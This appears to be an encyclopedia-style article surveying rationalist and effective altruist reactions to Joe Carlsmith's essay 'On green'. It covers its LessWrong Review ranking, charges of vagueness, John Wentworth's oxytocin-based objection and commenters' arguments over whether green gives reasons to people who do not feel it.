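# Responses to Joe Carlsmith's "On green": criticisms and defences among rationalists and AI safety researchers

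## What the essays argue and how widely they were taken up

"On green" is a March 2024 essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on the risks of advanced AI. It is about an outlook that values nature, tradition and acceptance, and why people who worry a great deal about AI tend to find that outlook foolish. Carlsmith published a sequel, "On attunement", within days. Both essays belong to "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", a series he published over the first half of that year. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of what a human mind can do.) In the series he asks how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek power or to share it.

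Carlsmith addresses two communities. Rationalists, who gather mainly on the internet forum LessWrong, try to improve their own reasoning, and many of them came to worry about AI through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. Effective altruists, who have their own forum, the EA Forum, use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Carlsmith writes that these are the two ideological communities that have paid the most attention to AI risk so far, and he is struck by how little green they have.

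### The colours and deep atheism

The colours come from Magic: The Gathering, a fantasy card game. Mark Rosewater, the game's head designer, developed a philosophy for each of its five colours, and the rationalist writer Duncan Sabien drew on Rosewater's work to describe what motivates people. In Sabien's version, each colour has a goal and a default way of pursuing it. Blue, for instance, stands for perfection through knowledge, and black for satisfaction through ruthlessness. The colours are arranged in a ring, and each has affinities with its neighbours and conflicts with the colours opposite. Carlsmith, who does not play the game, uses this scheme loosely, reducing white to morality, blue to knowledge, black to power and red to passion.

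Carlsmith explains green through examples rather than a one-word definition. They include environmentalism, Yoda, Hayao Miyazaki's film *Princess Mononoke* and the island village in *Moana*. He also associates green with yin, by which he means receiving and letting be, as opposed to yang, which is acting and controlling.

In this scheme, effective altruism is white, blue and black, and rationalism is blue and black. Carlsmith connects the absence of green with what he calls deep atheism, and the subtitle of "On green" on his Substack refers to a "philosophical vibe" that contrasts with it. A deep atheist does not believe in God and also distrusts Nature, because it produced cancer and parasites, and distrusts bare intelligence, because a very clever mind can still want something terrible. LessWrong's summary of his earlier essay on deep atheism extends this mistrust to parents, institutions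 and Reason itself, leaving "contingent human hearts" as the only source of goodness.

Someone with this view of the world sees green as one of the main mistakes a person can make. It is the attitude of people who told rationalists to accept death and effective altruists to accept the suffering of wild animals. Its adherents were arguably wrong about economic growth, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. The same person would ask why curing cancer is acceptable if curing death would interfere too much with nature.

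Carlsmith sympathises with many of these complaints, but he fears that people practised at spotting the error in green will be unable to see anything else in it, which he calls green-blindness. This diagnosis is hard to argue about, because anyone who hears it can reply that there was nothing to see. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether he can describe what the green-blind are missing.

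### Two kinds of wizard

Carlsmith begins with two fantasy stories. In Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, the boy Ged becomes apprentice to Ogion the Silent, who once prevented an earthquake by calming a mountain and now lives in the forest and keeps goats. Ogion lets the rain fall on him, though other wizards use magic to ward it off. Ged wants to learn spells, but Ogion teaches him about herbs and seedpods. Later, at wizarding school, Ged learns the reason for this restraint, which is that the world is in Equilibrium and a wizard must not change even a pebble until he knows what good and evil will follow.

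Yudkowsky's story "The Sword of the Good" (2009) opens in what could be the same world. A wizard warns the hero that a Lord of Dark means to cast a spell that will destroy the Equilibrium, and the hero believes him. When the hero meets the Lord of Dark, the Lord of Dark replies with contempt that some people live in castles while others starve in huts, that plague strikes in some years and not in others, and that wizards say "Equilibrium" when they don't want to bother. The hero changes sides and kills the wizard who warned him, because the spell requires a wizard's death. He has the Lord of Dark touch a sword that kills anyone with bad intentions. The Lord of Dark survives, and the hero waits for the world he knows to end.

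Carlsmith grants that the speech has force against Le Guin's wizards, an all-male caste who hold themselves apart and do rather little for anyone. The ending troubles him because he reads the spell as a metaphor for AGI. The sword tests only for good intentions, nobody will be able to hold the Lord of Dark to account afterwards, and the hero has killed on request without asking whether there was another way. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have meant readers to feel uneasy here, and Yudkowsky certainly does not favour building AGI as fast as possible in real life. But Carlsmith thinks the same philosophy underlies both the story and Yudkowsky's real-life views, namely that somebody has to take control of the universe and the question is who should.

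Carlsmith points out the irony that what Yudkowsky fears from AI is a conservative's nightmare. Change comes much too fast, and one newcomer overrules everything that was there before, as an invasive species does. Carlsmith even suggests that researchers who try to design AIs that accept correction are looking for something green without having a name for it. The parallel is only suggestive, since a person can dread a takeover purely for what the invader wants, with no special regard for the existing ecosystem. Carlsmith concedes that people who write about AI risk have traditionally had no such regard.

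### What green adds

Rationalists already have ways of making sense of green, which Carlsmith sorts by colour. Green-according-to-blue is a warning about ignorance. Ecosystems and societies are complicated, so people should find out why something is there before removing it. Green-according-to-white is a warning against trampling on the rights and interests of others. Green-according-to-black is advice to the weak not to spend their strength on perpetual motion machines or on preventing the heat death of the universe. Carlsmith accepts that green includes all of this. These translations are attractive because a person can adopt them without believing that being natural makes things good.

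Carlsmith considers whether green is more than caution about human ignorance and weakness, or respect for other people's rights. Yudkowsky expects human ignorance and weakness to change drastically once AGI arrives. If green were only caution about them, people would need much less of it from then on. Carlsmith thinks they might need somewhat less, but part of him suspects that people with that kind of power would need the green virtues "all the more". This is closer to a conviction than an argument. It also doesn't count against green-according-to-white, since other people would presumably keep their rights after AGI. In a footnote, he adds that green-minded people tend to refuse the question of how they would feel if they had unlimited knowledge and power. Philosophers find this maddening, but he half suspects there is some wisdom in it.

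Carlsmith puts the most emphasis on what the translations leave out, which he names as attunement, respect and joy. He cares most about attunement and devotes the whole sequel to it. LessWrong summarises attunement as "a meaning-laden receptivity to the world", distinct from both knowledge and passion.

Carlsmith distinguishes respect from obeying moral rules. He feels respect in front of an ancient redwood, though he would not say that the tree has rights, and he feels it toward tradition too. A follower of Yudkowsky would say that the past has authority over you only to the extent that it is good by your own values. Carlsmith replies that your values may refer to things outside your head, including your lineage, and if they do, you have to look at those things to find out what you care about.

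Carlsmith's most elaborate example is an emissary from an alien civilisation, billions of years old and far more intelligent than any human. He would be frightened of it, and would wonder what it wanted and what he owed it. But he thinks that if he only judged its "capabilities" and "values" by his own standards, he would leave out any interest in how it judged him, or in what he might learn by trying to understand it on its own terms. His proposed model is a child among adults, some of whom may be dangerous. The child is respectful and clever, and stands up for itself. He admits that he has not managed to define this kind of respect, and that it may not hold up when thought through.

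Joy is Carlsmith's answer to green-according-to-black, in which people put up with the limits of their power because they have to. He observes that many things people love, such as surfing, conversation and dancing with a partner, depend on something they do not control. He retells the story in which God has complete control, finds that love is missing, and makes free creatures who can turn against him. Carlsmith rejects the story's metaphysics, because a creator either settles what his creatures will value or lets some other process settle it, but he thinks the story captures a real preference. Humans evolved in a world they had to respond to and could not command, so it is not very surprising that they learned to enjoy responding.

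From this he draws a worry opposite to the usual one about AI. He imagines that AGI goes well and people can control nearly everything, and asks, "What is love if you can design your lover?" Carlsmith does not conclude that such a future would be worse than the present, and he still wants cancer defeated. Of his three additions, this one is the easiest for a sceptic to accept, because sceptics very likely already enjoy something they don't control and can count it among their existing values.

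### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith also has reservations about green. In a lecture on utopia, Le Guin described a society with a modest standard of living that has learned to get by without destroying itself or its neighbours, and said she could barely hope for that much. Carlsmith would prefer such a society to extinction, but he wants people to aim far higher. He calls green's tendency to passivity one of his big problems with it. His best guess is that a lot of the value of the future lies in quite radical change, and that the wrong sort of green could lead humanity "catastrophically astray".

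An appendix discusses the philosophical difficulty of moving from what *is* to what *ought* to be. Green respect often treats a thing's mere existence as a reason to keep it. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a careful version of this idea. He thought that someone who could tear down All Souls College and replace it with something better would have at least some reason not to, simply because All Souls is valuable and already exists. Carlsmith sees a similar feeling in the people who wept for the last male northern white rhino but do not weep for all the species that never existed.

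He doubts that anyone can turn the feeling into a principle. Nature is a questionable guide because it includes ants that raid other colonies and raise the captured young as labourers. A worse problem is that nature includes everything, even styrofoam and logging. Whatever a person chooses to do is part of nature, so an instruction to follow nature cannot help anybody choose.

Carlsmith offers one defence of green. Deep atheists believe that nature is all there is, so they too must find their ethics in some part of it, usually their own hearts, which evolution made. They therefore also face the gap between "is" and "ought", and cannot dismiss green out of hand. This defence gives no reason to trust any part of nature beyond one's own heart, and Carlsmith says he has less sympathy for people who try to read off what nature as a whole wants.

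### Reception on the two forums

The essay was popular on LessWrong. A curator promoted it, despite feeling "a bit weird" about having already promoted two other long posts in the series. By June 2026 it had 337 points and 47 comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, and was the 25th highest-scoring post of 2024. "Gentleness and the artificial Other", from the start of the series, had 322 points. "On green" drew few comments for its score. A communications strategy statement by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, had slightly fewer points but 218 comments.

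It did far better in the LessWrong Annual Review, in which users vote on which posts at least a year old have lasted. Users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024. Of the nominated posts, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and LessWrong displayed the top 50. Carlsmith took first place, almost certainly with "On green", which opens LessWrong's list of the year's best posts. Six of the top 50 were his, all from the series.

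The essay ranked 25th by points but first in the Review, which suggests that it stayed with people beyond the week of publication. However, only 363 people voted, of whom 135 cast six or more votes, and they were regulars with enough interest to take part. Voting for the essay also did not necessarily mean endorsing green. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thanked Carlsmith in his review for pointing so well at something Wentworth dislikes. Another reviewer reread the entire series and was still confused about why it had ranked so high, since Carlsmith seemed to end up near where most rationalists had started.

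The Review's organisers also doubted that the leading posts were being examined closely enough. In January 2026, in *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review*, they extended the discussion period and asked for more in-depth reviews, "especially critical ones". "On green" had three reviews by the end of the process.

The essay drew much less discussion on the EA Forum, where Carlsmith's cross-post has one short comment, recommending the Big Five and HEXACO as personality tests with better evidence behind them. This is weak evidence that effective altruists were indifferent, since many of them read LessWrong and could have joined the argument there. One team that surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers linked to the essay when it posted its findings on both forums in May 2024.

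## The charge that green is vague and idealises nature

The harshest assessment of "On green" came from the same Annual Review that ranked it first. One of the essay's three reviewers called it frustrating, writing that philosophers may use metaphor heavily if they eventually turn it into something definite, and that Carlsmith hadn't. After LessWrong displayed this verdict prominently, the reviewer reread the whole series to check that it was fair, in case one of the other essays made the metaphor definite.

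### Length and payoff

In the second verdict, the reviewer now thought that Carlsmith did get somewhere, but still not nearly far enough to justify what was almost a book. The reviewer called the writing "exquisite" and said people might read the essays instead of watching a film, or listen to them in place of six hours of other entertainment. But the reviewer thought the valid questions in them would have fitted into a few paragraphs.

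The reviewer then tried to summarise Carlsmith's advice. In this summary, people should respect what they don't understand and not discard it too early, and intuition may be a valid guide to their values. They should love nature but not trust it, be gentle once they have enough power to protect what they love, and be open to finding new things to love. The reviewer thought Carlsmith firmly agreed with Yudkowsky on the points about nature, gentleness and openness. The reviewer also took away the idea that DNA generates people's values but contact with the world shapes them, so nobody has a finished "true heart" to consult, and people should leave room for new values without overwriting the old ones.

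The complaint about length would be hard to answer if this list covered Carlsmith's conclusions, but it leaves out the claims that a follower of Yudkowsky would be most likely to dispute. A reader could accept everything on the list and still reject those claims. "Respect what you don't understand" is green-according-to-blue, the version that treats green as caution about ignorance. Carlsmith goes further, suggesting that even someone who had extracted all the knowledge and power a tradition contains shouldn't simply toss it aside. The list also omits his claim that people enjoy not being in control, and his worry that a future of near-total control would take away some of that enjoyment.

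The reviewer could reply that Carlsmith doesn't argue for these claims well enough for them to belong in a summary. That would be a fair complaint, but it fits poorly with the reviewer's other complaint, that readers surely believed all of this already. Another reviewer, who voted for every post in the series, mostly agreed with what Carlsmith argues directly but disagreed with some of his "anti-Yudkowsky" messages, so at least one admirer thought he was disagreeing with Yudkowsky. Carlsmith ends up close to Yudkowsky on how much of the world he is willing to change, but differs from him more on what people might lose by changing it.

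The critical reviewer also thought the subject could wait. They liked ethical philosophy and had spent plenty of time on it, but thought the urgency of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people want, made it far more important than most other topics. They expected developers to build AI that follows its operators' intentions, and thought that humanity, if it survives the dangerous period, could then take its time over questions of value. They accepted Carlsmith's warning against locking in the future prematurely, but said he could have made it much more directly. The argument for waiting depends on people heeding that warning, because the questions can wait only if nobody settles them by accident in the meantime.

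### Terms without definitions

Another reader enjoyed the essay and at times felt close to grasping green, but could not afterwards explain to anyone else the part of green that doesn't belong to another colour. This reader blamed Carlsmith's habit of building something up and demolishing it a few paragraphs later, and asked for a "green for dummies version". In April 2024, a LessWrong user posted a one-page outline of the essay's series, which was still coming out.

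Another commenter found Carlsmith's use of "yin" and "yang" confusing, and skimming Wikipedia didn't help. They later found the explanation in his earlier essay on deep atheism, which he had linked to. This is a fault of presentation, common in a series whose author hopes each part can be read alone.

The same commenter's more serious complaint was that Carlsmith seemed to use "God" for something ineffable, and they weren't sure the concept was coherent. Carlsmith uses the word in two senses in his appendix. When he discusses the difference between killing and letting die, God is whatever lies beyond a person's own agency, and so sets the default course of events. Later, God is "the Real", and only this wider sense raises the problem that whatever a person chooses is already part of nature. God in the narrower sense can offer guidance, because a person can compare the default with the alternatives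 and give it some extra weight. Carlsmith calls taking guidance from God "questionably coherent", but he doesn't say whether the narrower sense would make the idea coherent.

One commenter objected that Carlsmith's story of a God who gives up control in order to be loved is reasoning from fictional evidence. Whoever made up the story needed God to choose freedom in order to explain why there is evil, the commenter argued, so God's choice tells us nothing about what is worth wanting. The commenter suggested a plainer example, a patron who gives an artist money and no instructions because the artist will do better without them. This is easier to believe, but it changes the point, as the commenter half suspected. The patron gives up control to get a better painting, whereas Carlsmith is talking about people who enjoy the other party's independence for its own sake. His examples of dancing and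 conversation make that case well without the story.

Respect is the biggest gap in Carlsmith's account of green, and he admits he has not fully explained it. Casually felling an ancient redwood seems wrong to him, even when he sets aside the chance that the forest contains the next vaccine, other people's enjoyment of the tree and the many animals that depend on it. Nor does he think the tree is conscious. He writes, "I wish I had a clearer account." He also concedes that such feelings vary with a living thing's size, age and charisma, which seem like arbitrary grounds for moral concern. When he lists the colours again at the start of *On attunement*, he says he hasn't found one word to sum up green.

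Green has no definition that would settle new cases, but that doesn't make the word empty. A commenter who identified as blue proposed replacing it with a precise rule that people should not destroy what is rare and hard to replace without a good reason. If redwoods were the most common plants on Earth, this commenter would happily cut down a few hundred to make room for a new Walmart. Carlsmith describes the tree's "presence and dignity", which a redwood would seem to keep even if redwoods were common. The two accounts therefore seem to give different answers about the same tree, which would be impossible if green were empty.

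### Not having to strive

One commenter offered a definition of green, which Carlsmith had not. They admired his account of how the other colours see green, but said the green part of themselves did not fully recognise his description. They wrote that "Green is the idea that you don't have to strive towards anything," so anyone who values green as a means to some further goal has missed the point. In their view, people who stop striving also stop seeing the world in terms of how to get what they want, and can actually look at the redwoods. They then feel awe, and a sense that the motives that set people against each other are in some way illusions. Someone who cuts down a redwood hurts himself by shutting off the part of him that could have appreciated it. The commenter admitted that knowing this may not save the tree, but said it makes acceptance easier because deep down nobody is your enemy.

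This is much clearer than anything in the essay, but people disagreed about whether it was green. One commenter classed the part about acceptance as green-according-to-black and said their own idea of green was "much more ecofascist-y". The original commenter thought this was backwards, since black sees the world as full of adversaries. Another commenter, who knew the game's colour combinations well, assigned ecofascism to white, green and black together.

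The most substantial objection was that the definition leaves out what green is supposed to respect. On this view, green depends on a boundary between oneself and something else that deserves regard. Cutting down a redwood destroys that other being in favour of one's own power, and no improvement in anyone's state of mind, including the logger's, makes up for it.

Both sides can find support in Carlsmith's essay. In discussing respect, he says that green is traditionally interested in blurring the line between self and world, until in the limit everything turns out to have been God all along. On joy, he sides with the philosopher Martin Buber, who objected to spiritual teachings that aim to dissolve a person into the world and wanted people to meet the world face to face. Carlsmith says he has always found this vision more resonant. One commenter protested that many kinds of Buddhism, which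 Buber had in mind, don't require dissolution as a goal. Another thought Carlsmith should have favoured blurring the line, and recommended the environmental philosopher Val Plumwood. In their reading, Plumwood would reject even the language of accepting nature, because it assumes that the person accepting it is separate from it.

If green is incoherent anywhere, it is probably in holding both that separateness is an illusion and that a tree is a distinct being. The two ideas don't strictly contradict each other, since parents can see themselves in their children and still treat them as other people. But they lead to different conduct, because the first is a reason to make peace with the logger and the second is a reason to stop him. Carlsmith's stated preference for Buber suggests he would lean towards the second, but he never says that green can't include both.

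### Tigers and cartoons

The definition also led critics to say that green idealises nature. One replied that only a person who isn't starving, freezing or running from a tiger can say that there is no need to strive, and that modern civilisation has protected people from nature so thoroughly that they have lost sight of what it is usually like. The critic argued that self-preservation is the first thing any living creature strives for, and called it "the greenest thing there is". Another commenter complained that green relies on a cartoonish picture, closer to *Pocahontas* or any other Disney film than to real nature, and that it relies on the other colours to keep that picture intact.

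Carlsmith rather invites this charge, because his first illustrations of green include the happy endings and villages of children's films. Even a reader who loved the essay thought people with a green outlook tend to ignore the uglier parts of nature. In this reader's view, they imagine death as slipping away peacefully in one's sleep, and associate slow decay with black instead.

A defender answered that no colour is viable on its own. In the game's terms, fighting a tiger is red and green, while swarms and rot are black and green. The defender's examples of pure green were prehistoric people telling ghost stories around a campfire, cats in a sunbeam, and bears lazily going off to hibernate. When an animal has to strive for something, it mixes in another colour: "Green can't keep you alive, and that's okay, it isn't meant to." The defender added that when humans and other animals relax,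 their muscles loosen and their blood goes to digestion, and that people's minds wander, which is often when they find creative solutions.

This shows that rest is as natural as fighting, but it has two problems as a defence of green. If everything violent in nature belongs partly to some other colour, nothing observed in a forest could count against green's picture of nature. The defence also reduces green to an appreciation of rest, which is much less than Carlsmith wants from it. The rules of the game can't settle the matter either, because he uses the colours only loosely.

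Another reply was that the critic had the history wrong, because the receptive, spiritual side of green is far older than modern comfort and people probably need very little material security to indulge in it. The critic accepted this about yin, but not about the popular image of green, and doubted that yin mattered much until agriculture gave people more stability, especially in the higher classes. Neither side cited evidence, though the defender's list of green things included a cave covered in the handprints of hundreds of generations. Such prehistoric caves suggest that people without farms had time for more than survival.

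Carlsmith is less sentimental about nature than his opening examples imply, and a person can evidently have a green response to something without believing it is kind. Besides the ants in his appendix, Carlsmith discusses the gods and spirits in Miyazaki's films, who mix gentleness with violence, and thinks that some kind of respect for them is often apt anyway. One commenter proposed Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* as the greenest book of all. In the passage they quoted, a man on a planet where only dead forms have prevailed feels awe at what he has just watched and wants to ask that people leave the place alone.

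A green response can acknowledge danger and still be unwise. One reader who described their orientation as green objected to Carlsmith's remark that he would obviously be scared of an ancient alien superintelligence. This reader would feel blessed to meet it. They wrote that if it decided to kill them, "it really do be like that sometimes", and fear would do nothing to prevent it. They granted that sensitivity to danger protects people, but thought that green simply feels better. Accepting the danger in advance seems more worrying than idealising nature.

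### A name for something missing

Some readers thought the vagueness was worth tolerating. A favourable reviewer credited Carlsmith with clarifying a subtle blind spot in a lot of thinking about AI risk that extends well beyond Yudkowsky. The reviewer agreed that Carlsmith relies on soft metaphor and on explaining what green is not, and found the insights hard to compress. But after reading the essay, they realised that the stance they and others take when thinking about superintelligence excludes some deep intuitions that are especially hard to turn into forceful arguments. They couldn't easily say what those intuitions were, but they could now at least tell people that "some kind of green thing" was missing.

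The LessWrong curator who promoted the essay valued it for a similar reason. It didn't resolve the curator's long-standing confusions and internal conflicts, but it supplied language for thinking "fairly clearly" about the problem. This modest claim is compatible with most of what the critical reviewer wrote, because a name can be useful before anyone has a theory of the thing it names.

This name is useful only if people can apply it to new cases. One commenter saw a lack of green in Father, the villain of the anime series *Fullmetal Alchemist: Brotherhood*, which Carlsmith doesn't discuss. Father sees God only as a power to seize, and treats humans as tools or inconveniences. He never expresses anything like awe, and when he meets God he fails to recognise what he is seeing. Making this diagnosis took more than memorising the things Carlsmith associates with green, such as forests. Wentworth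 also says he recognises green when he encounters it, though he dislikes it and suspects that it comes down to the effects of the hormone oxytocin.

These cases suggest that green, like many familiar things, is hard to define, but that people can learn it from examples. They seem to learn a fairly narrow core, something like awe and regard for what one does not control. People disagree about what else green covers, as in the argument over striving, and there the word is undefined. This limits its use to the favourable reviewer, because a colleague who hears that a plan for superintelligence lacks some kind of green thing can't tell whether to add caution, respect or joy without asking.

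## Whether green gives reasons to people who do not feel it

### Why spare a redwood

Someone who feels nothing in front of a redwood needs a reason to care about what they are missing, not just a name for it. Carlsmith's redwood example shows how hard it is to give that reason, because none of the usual explanations of why felling the tree would be wrong satisfies him.

Carlsmith doubts that people join the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, in the hope of finding vaccines. Other people's love of a tree doesn't explain why they love it, and anyone who takes the suffering of wild animals seriously will find it hard to say whether a forest is good for the animals in it. The last possible reason to value the tree is that it is itself a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, and Carlsmith says that it "kind of" is.

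That leaves Carlsmith with a sense that the logger lacks respect. Readers who don't share that sense have only his report of it, while those who do can at least try to work out what it is a response to.

People who do not feel green can still have reasons to protect some of the same things. The self-described blue reader would spare redwoods because they are rare and hard to replace. This reader's general rule is "don't make the universe more boring", which also covers fossils and archaeological sites. But the reader would give up a few trees for the Apollo missions if redwood were the obvious material for Moon rockets. The reader would also keep Jupiter and Saturn for future generations, but thought Uranus and Neptune "could probably be put to better use". Another commenter compared felling a rare tree to dropping a quest item in a video game, which players keep in case they need it later.

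These readers and Carlsmith would mostly treat today's redwoods the same way. They would disagree if people could regrow a thousand-year-old tree in an afternoon, because the blue rule would no longer protect such a tree.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who dislikes green, made the fullest case that it gives people like him no reasons. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* lists his essay among the reviews that the organiser announcing the Annual Review's results found particularly interesting, though these were generally not the ones they most agreed with.

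Wentworth starts from what green feels like. Rereading Carlsmith's examples of wholesomeness, such as the happy villages in children's films, he thought of oxytocin, a hormone associated with companionate love. Companionate love is the affection people have for family and close companions, as distinct from a crush. Some people report feeling this love toward all of humanity, and a few toward animals, all living things or the universe. Wentworth thinks people usually mean this feeling when they speak of a "deep connection" to something. Green may then be little more than companionate love directed at the world.

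He believes he can't feel companionate love, which would explain his distaste. The things on Carlsmith's list seem unremarkable to him, and he sees other people get carried away by them and sacrifice many of their other values. But he recognises that his lack of feeling could be a handicap, so although he doesn't value green for its own sake, he asks whether more of it would help him achieve goals he already has.

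Wentworth considers whether green might give reasons even to people who do not feel it, because people with normal oxytocin trust the world about as much as it deserves and his own deep atheism goes further than the facts warrant. He quickly rejects this because human brains are fairly good at working out what is useful. It would be bizarre, he argues, if they went wrong on exactly the things oxytocin affects and a quirk of the reward system happened to correct the error. He thinks it more likely that evolution made people want babies and families for their own sake, since they are not that useful to the person looking after them. This fix was crude and spread to other objects, so some people ended up loving trees. On this account, green is a terminal value, or close to one. Wentworth won't argue with people who have it, but he is sceptical of anyone who says that he needs it too.

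Wentworth's step about general reasoning is weaker than he makes it sound. Disgust kept people away from rotten meat long before anyone knew about bacteria, so an evolved feeling has sometimes guided people where reasoning couldn't. Wentworth could answer that people can now check what disgust was for, and that defenders of green should be able to do the same for green.

### What the evidence on oxytocin supports

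In *How I Learned That I Don't Feel Companionate Love* (2025), Wentworth set out his evidence that he lacks this feeling. He had wondered why people around him were happy in relationships that looked bad to him. Caleb Biddulph, a LessWrong user, suggested that he might not feel companionate love and described its physical sensations, which Wentworth didn't recognise. Looking back, Wentworth noticed that he hadn't reacted in the usual way to the deaths of pets. A former partner of ten years had wondered aloud whether he felt love as other people do.

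He then had his genome sequenced and checked the gene for the oxytocin receptor, the protein through which the hormone acts on cells. One of his two copies lacks a single letter of DNA near the start, which scrambles the rest of the protein. One good copy is usually enough, so he needed to know whether the other was faulty too. He found some smaller changes in the gene, and AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting protein structure, rated a couple of them as fairly harmful. But standard sequencing can't show which copy a change is on. To find out, he obtained his parents' genomes. One parent had the same deletion and both had the smaller changes, so he still couldn't tell whether his other copy was faulty.

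Wentworth's parents' results also give some reason for doubt. If the smaller changes are on his second copy, the parent with the missing letter almost certainly has the same combination and should have the same difficulty. One commenter asked whether anyone had ever found his parents unusual in this respect. Another thought serious damage was unlikely if neither parent was unusual. Wentworth also tried an oxytocin nasal spray with a couple of other people, and nobody noticed anything dramatic, but he doubts that a spray reaches the relevant circuits in anyone. He remains pretty confident that his oxytocin signalling is very weak or absent, based partly on evidence from his own life.

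Research on prairie voles, which are among the few mammals that mate for life, makes the link between the gene and the feeling less certain. In the 1990s, researchers found that voles could not bond when drugs blocked the oxytocin receptor. UCSF's *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the 'Love Hormone' Behind Pair Bonding* (2023) reports that a later team deleted the receptor gene, and the voles still bonded, gave birth and produced milk. Shah, a member of that team, said in Stanford Medicine's *Looking for love in all the wrong hormones* (2023) that most earlier work had relied on drugs, which can also affect cells outside the experiment. Another member, Devanand Manoli, told UCSF that oxytocin is "likely just one part of a much more complex genetic program".

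Scientists disagree about how much this overturns. BrainFacts' *ICYMI* (2023) suggests that oxytocin may act through other receptors, or that a brain that never had the usual receptor may rewire itself to compensate. Young, a researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Mind-blowing study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin*, still thinks the receptor is critical for bonding in animals born with it. He compares them to an orchestra that has always had a conductor and may struggle without one, whereas a street band that never had one gets along fine.

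If Wentworth's receptors are faulty, they have been since before birth, so on Young's comparison he belongs with the street band. A broken receptor would then be a poor explanation for an inability to bond. But voles are not people, and researchers can observe that a vole stays with its mate but not what it feels. Wentworth's report that he doesn't recognise companionate love is also better evidence about his feelings than anything in his genome. He may well lack the feeling for a reason other than his receptors.

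Some commenters offered themselves as counterexamples to the idea that green is the same feeling. One sometimes regrets being unable to hug everyone in the universe. At about four, after learning that peas are seeds, this commenter insisted that their mother throw a few frozen ones toward the trees whenever the family cooked them, so that some might grow. But when they read Carlsmith's essay, they thought, "Screw Green." Another commenter, who expects that they feel love about as strongly as most people or a little less, also disliked green. It felt to them like "narrative fit", as if people were treating real life as a story.

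These are only self-reports, but such people shouldn't exist if green is companionate love. Wentworth could still claim that green requires companionate love plus something else. Someone who felt no such love but was still moved by redwoods would refute that, but nobody in the thread claimed to be like this. The hypothesis also fits Carlsmith's villages better than his redwood, since people can be in awe of something without feeling affection for it. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, Wentworth still doesn't feel the pull of green, and his question about its usefulness remains.

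### Benefits that nobody foresees

In the first reply to Wentworth, a commenter objected that he had rejected only one story about why green might be useful, and that he had invented it himself. The commenter thought much of green's value comes from our being limited agents in a world with other minds. People who appreciate green would be more likely to respect Chesterton's fence, the rule against removing a fence before finding out why someone put it up. They would be less prone to the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each take a risky step alone and the most optimistic of them goes ahead, though most of the others think it a mistake. It would also be easier for others to have good reason to trust them. The commenter was much less inclined to think green would help a lone agent in a mindless universe.

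The commenter who had mentioned quest items objected that people who value green don't value it for these reasons. In the commenter's view, avoiding irreversible mistakes is a blue and black motive, and one the commenter already acted on. The commenter added that Carlsmith hadn't given a reason to accept green's own justifications, and that hearing that other people have feelings they can't justify was "not very convincing".

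The defender replied that people should often adopt a bit of green even when they can't see its use, because a reasonable share of the time it has a use they haven't seen yet. On this view, people don't have to value green for its own sake, but they do need some source of green responses other than blue reasoning about each case.

This is a good answer to Wentworth's point about general reasoning, because a person can reason that their own reasoning misses things and adopt a habit to make up for it. But the defender doesn't say how often the habit helps, so Wentworth can't tell whether adopting it would leave him better off. A habit of caution would presumably also have favoured green's opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which is on Carlsmith's list of complaints against green.

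### Floating, sleeping and sparrows

A bioinformatician offered two examples from their own life. As an anxious child learning to swim, they panicked, fought to stay up and got a nose full of water, when they should have relaxed and let the water carry them. Much later, they read a chapter of a textbook on model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, several times without understanding it. They gave up and went to bed, and the next day it made sense. They called sleeping on a problem the "ultimate Green strategy" because it requires you to be passive.

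Both examples show that yielding can work better than effort, but neither requires respect for water or sleep. Someone as unmoved by green as Wentworth could learn to float because he wants to breathe.

The bioinformatician's example of curiosity is better. They had always loved the general parts of biology, such as evolution, but found the particular parts a tangle of letters and graphs. Studying computer security changed this, because a system's weaknesses come from its peculiarities, and finding them takes curiosity about that system. They later came to love immunology and cancer biology the same way. Their model was the biologist in Jeff VanderMeer's novel *Annihilation*, who loses hours watching a tidal pool and gives one of its squid a nickname. An investigator can't know beforehand which detail will matter, so someone who enjoys the details for their own sake will probably look longer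 than someone who wants a quick result. Another commenter wrote that people with a blue outlook can start to treat evidence as a tool for winning arguments, and saw green as a reminder to be receptive to what they find.

The bioinformatician also thought that Wentworth might have overlooked green's successes because the modern world has absorbed them. Before that, serious people planned whole economies from the centre, and China's government tried to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain. The sparrows also ate insects, so crop pests multiplied once they were gone. The bioinformatician agreed that deep atheism is correct, but warned that people who believe it easily come to see the world as an enemy, when it is neutral and can sometimes organise itself well if left alone. They added that Wentworth might be the sort of person who can learn all this without green.

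### Is it only a lack of skill?

Another commenter asked exactly what Wentworth was rejecting, and described four levels of thinking about complicated systems. At the first, people do whatever looks useful. At the second, they find that this made things worse, as when they kill all the wolves and the deer population explodes. At the third, they resolve not to be idiots about schemes that only look useful. At the fourth, they discover that the environment is even subtler than they thought and that they were still being idiots, so they conclude that they have to actually respect it. The commenter assumed that Wentworth accepted the lesson about the wolves, and asked whether he thought people at the fourth level should just get better at blue, black and white, or whether a green attitude might be easier to keep up than a long list of separate cautions.

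One commenter objected that avoiding such mistakes is fundamentally a matter of skill, even if no human yet has enough of it. The commenter wrote that people often try something with a hopeless method, fail, and then declare it "beyond the ken of man". The sparrow campaign fits this objection quite well, because its planners needed to know what sparrows eat, and a competent ornithologist could have told them without revering sparrows.

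A commenter replied that green also concerns relationships, bodies and politics, and that people may never run out of systems they handle badly. Even superintelligent humans might struggle with relationships and politics, because they would make them as complicated as their new abilities allowed. The commenter called the resulting caution a kind of small-c conservatism and thought it was the instrumental part of green. The commenter also loved these systems, and considered that love the terminal part.

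This is the best argument in the thread for thinking that green would stay useful after AGI. A rival or a spouse who gets cleverer along with you may stay as hard to predict as before, whereas a forest doesn't become harder to understand as ecologists improve. But the argument supports caution about other minds and gives little reason for caution about redwoods. It is also still a case for green-according-to-blue, and Carlsmith wanted more than that.

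### When the benefit depends on caring

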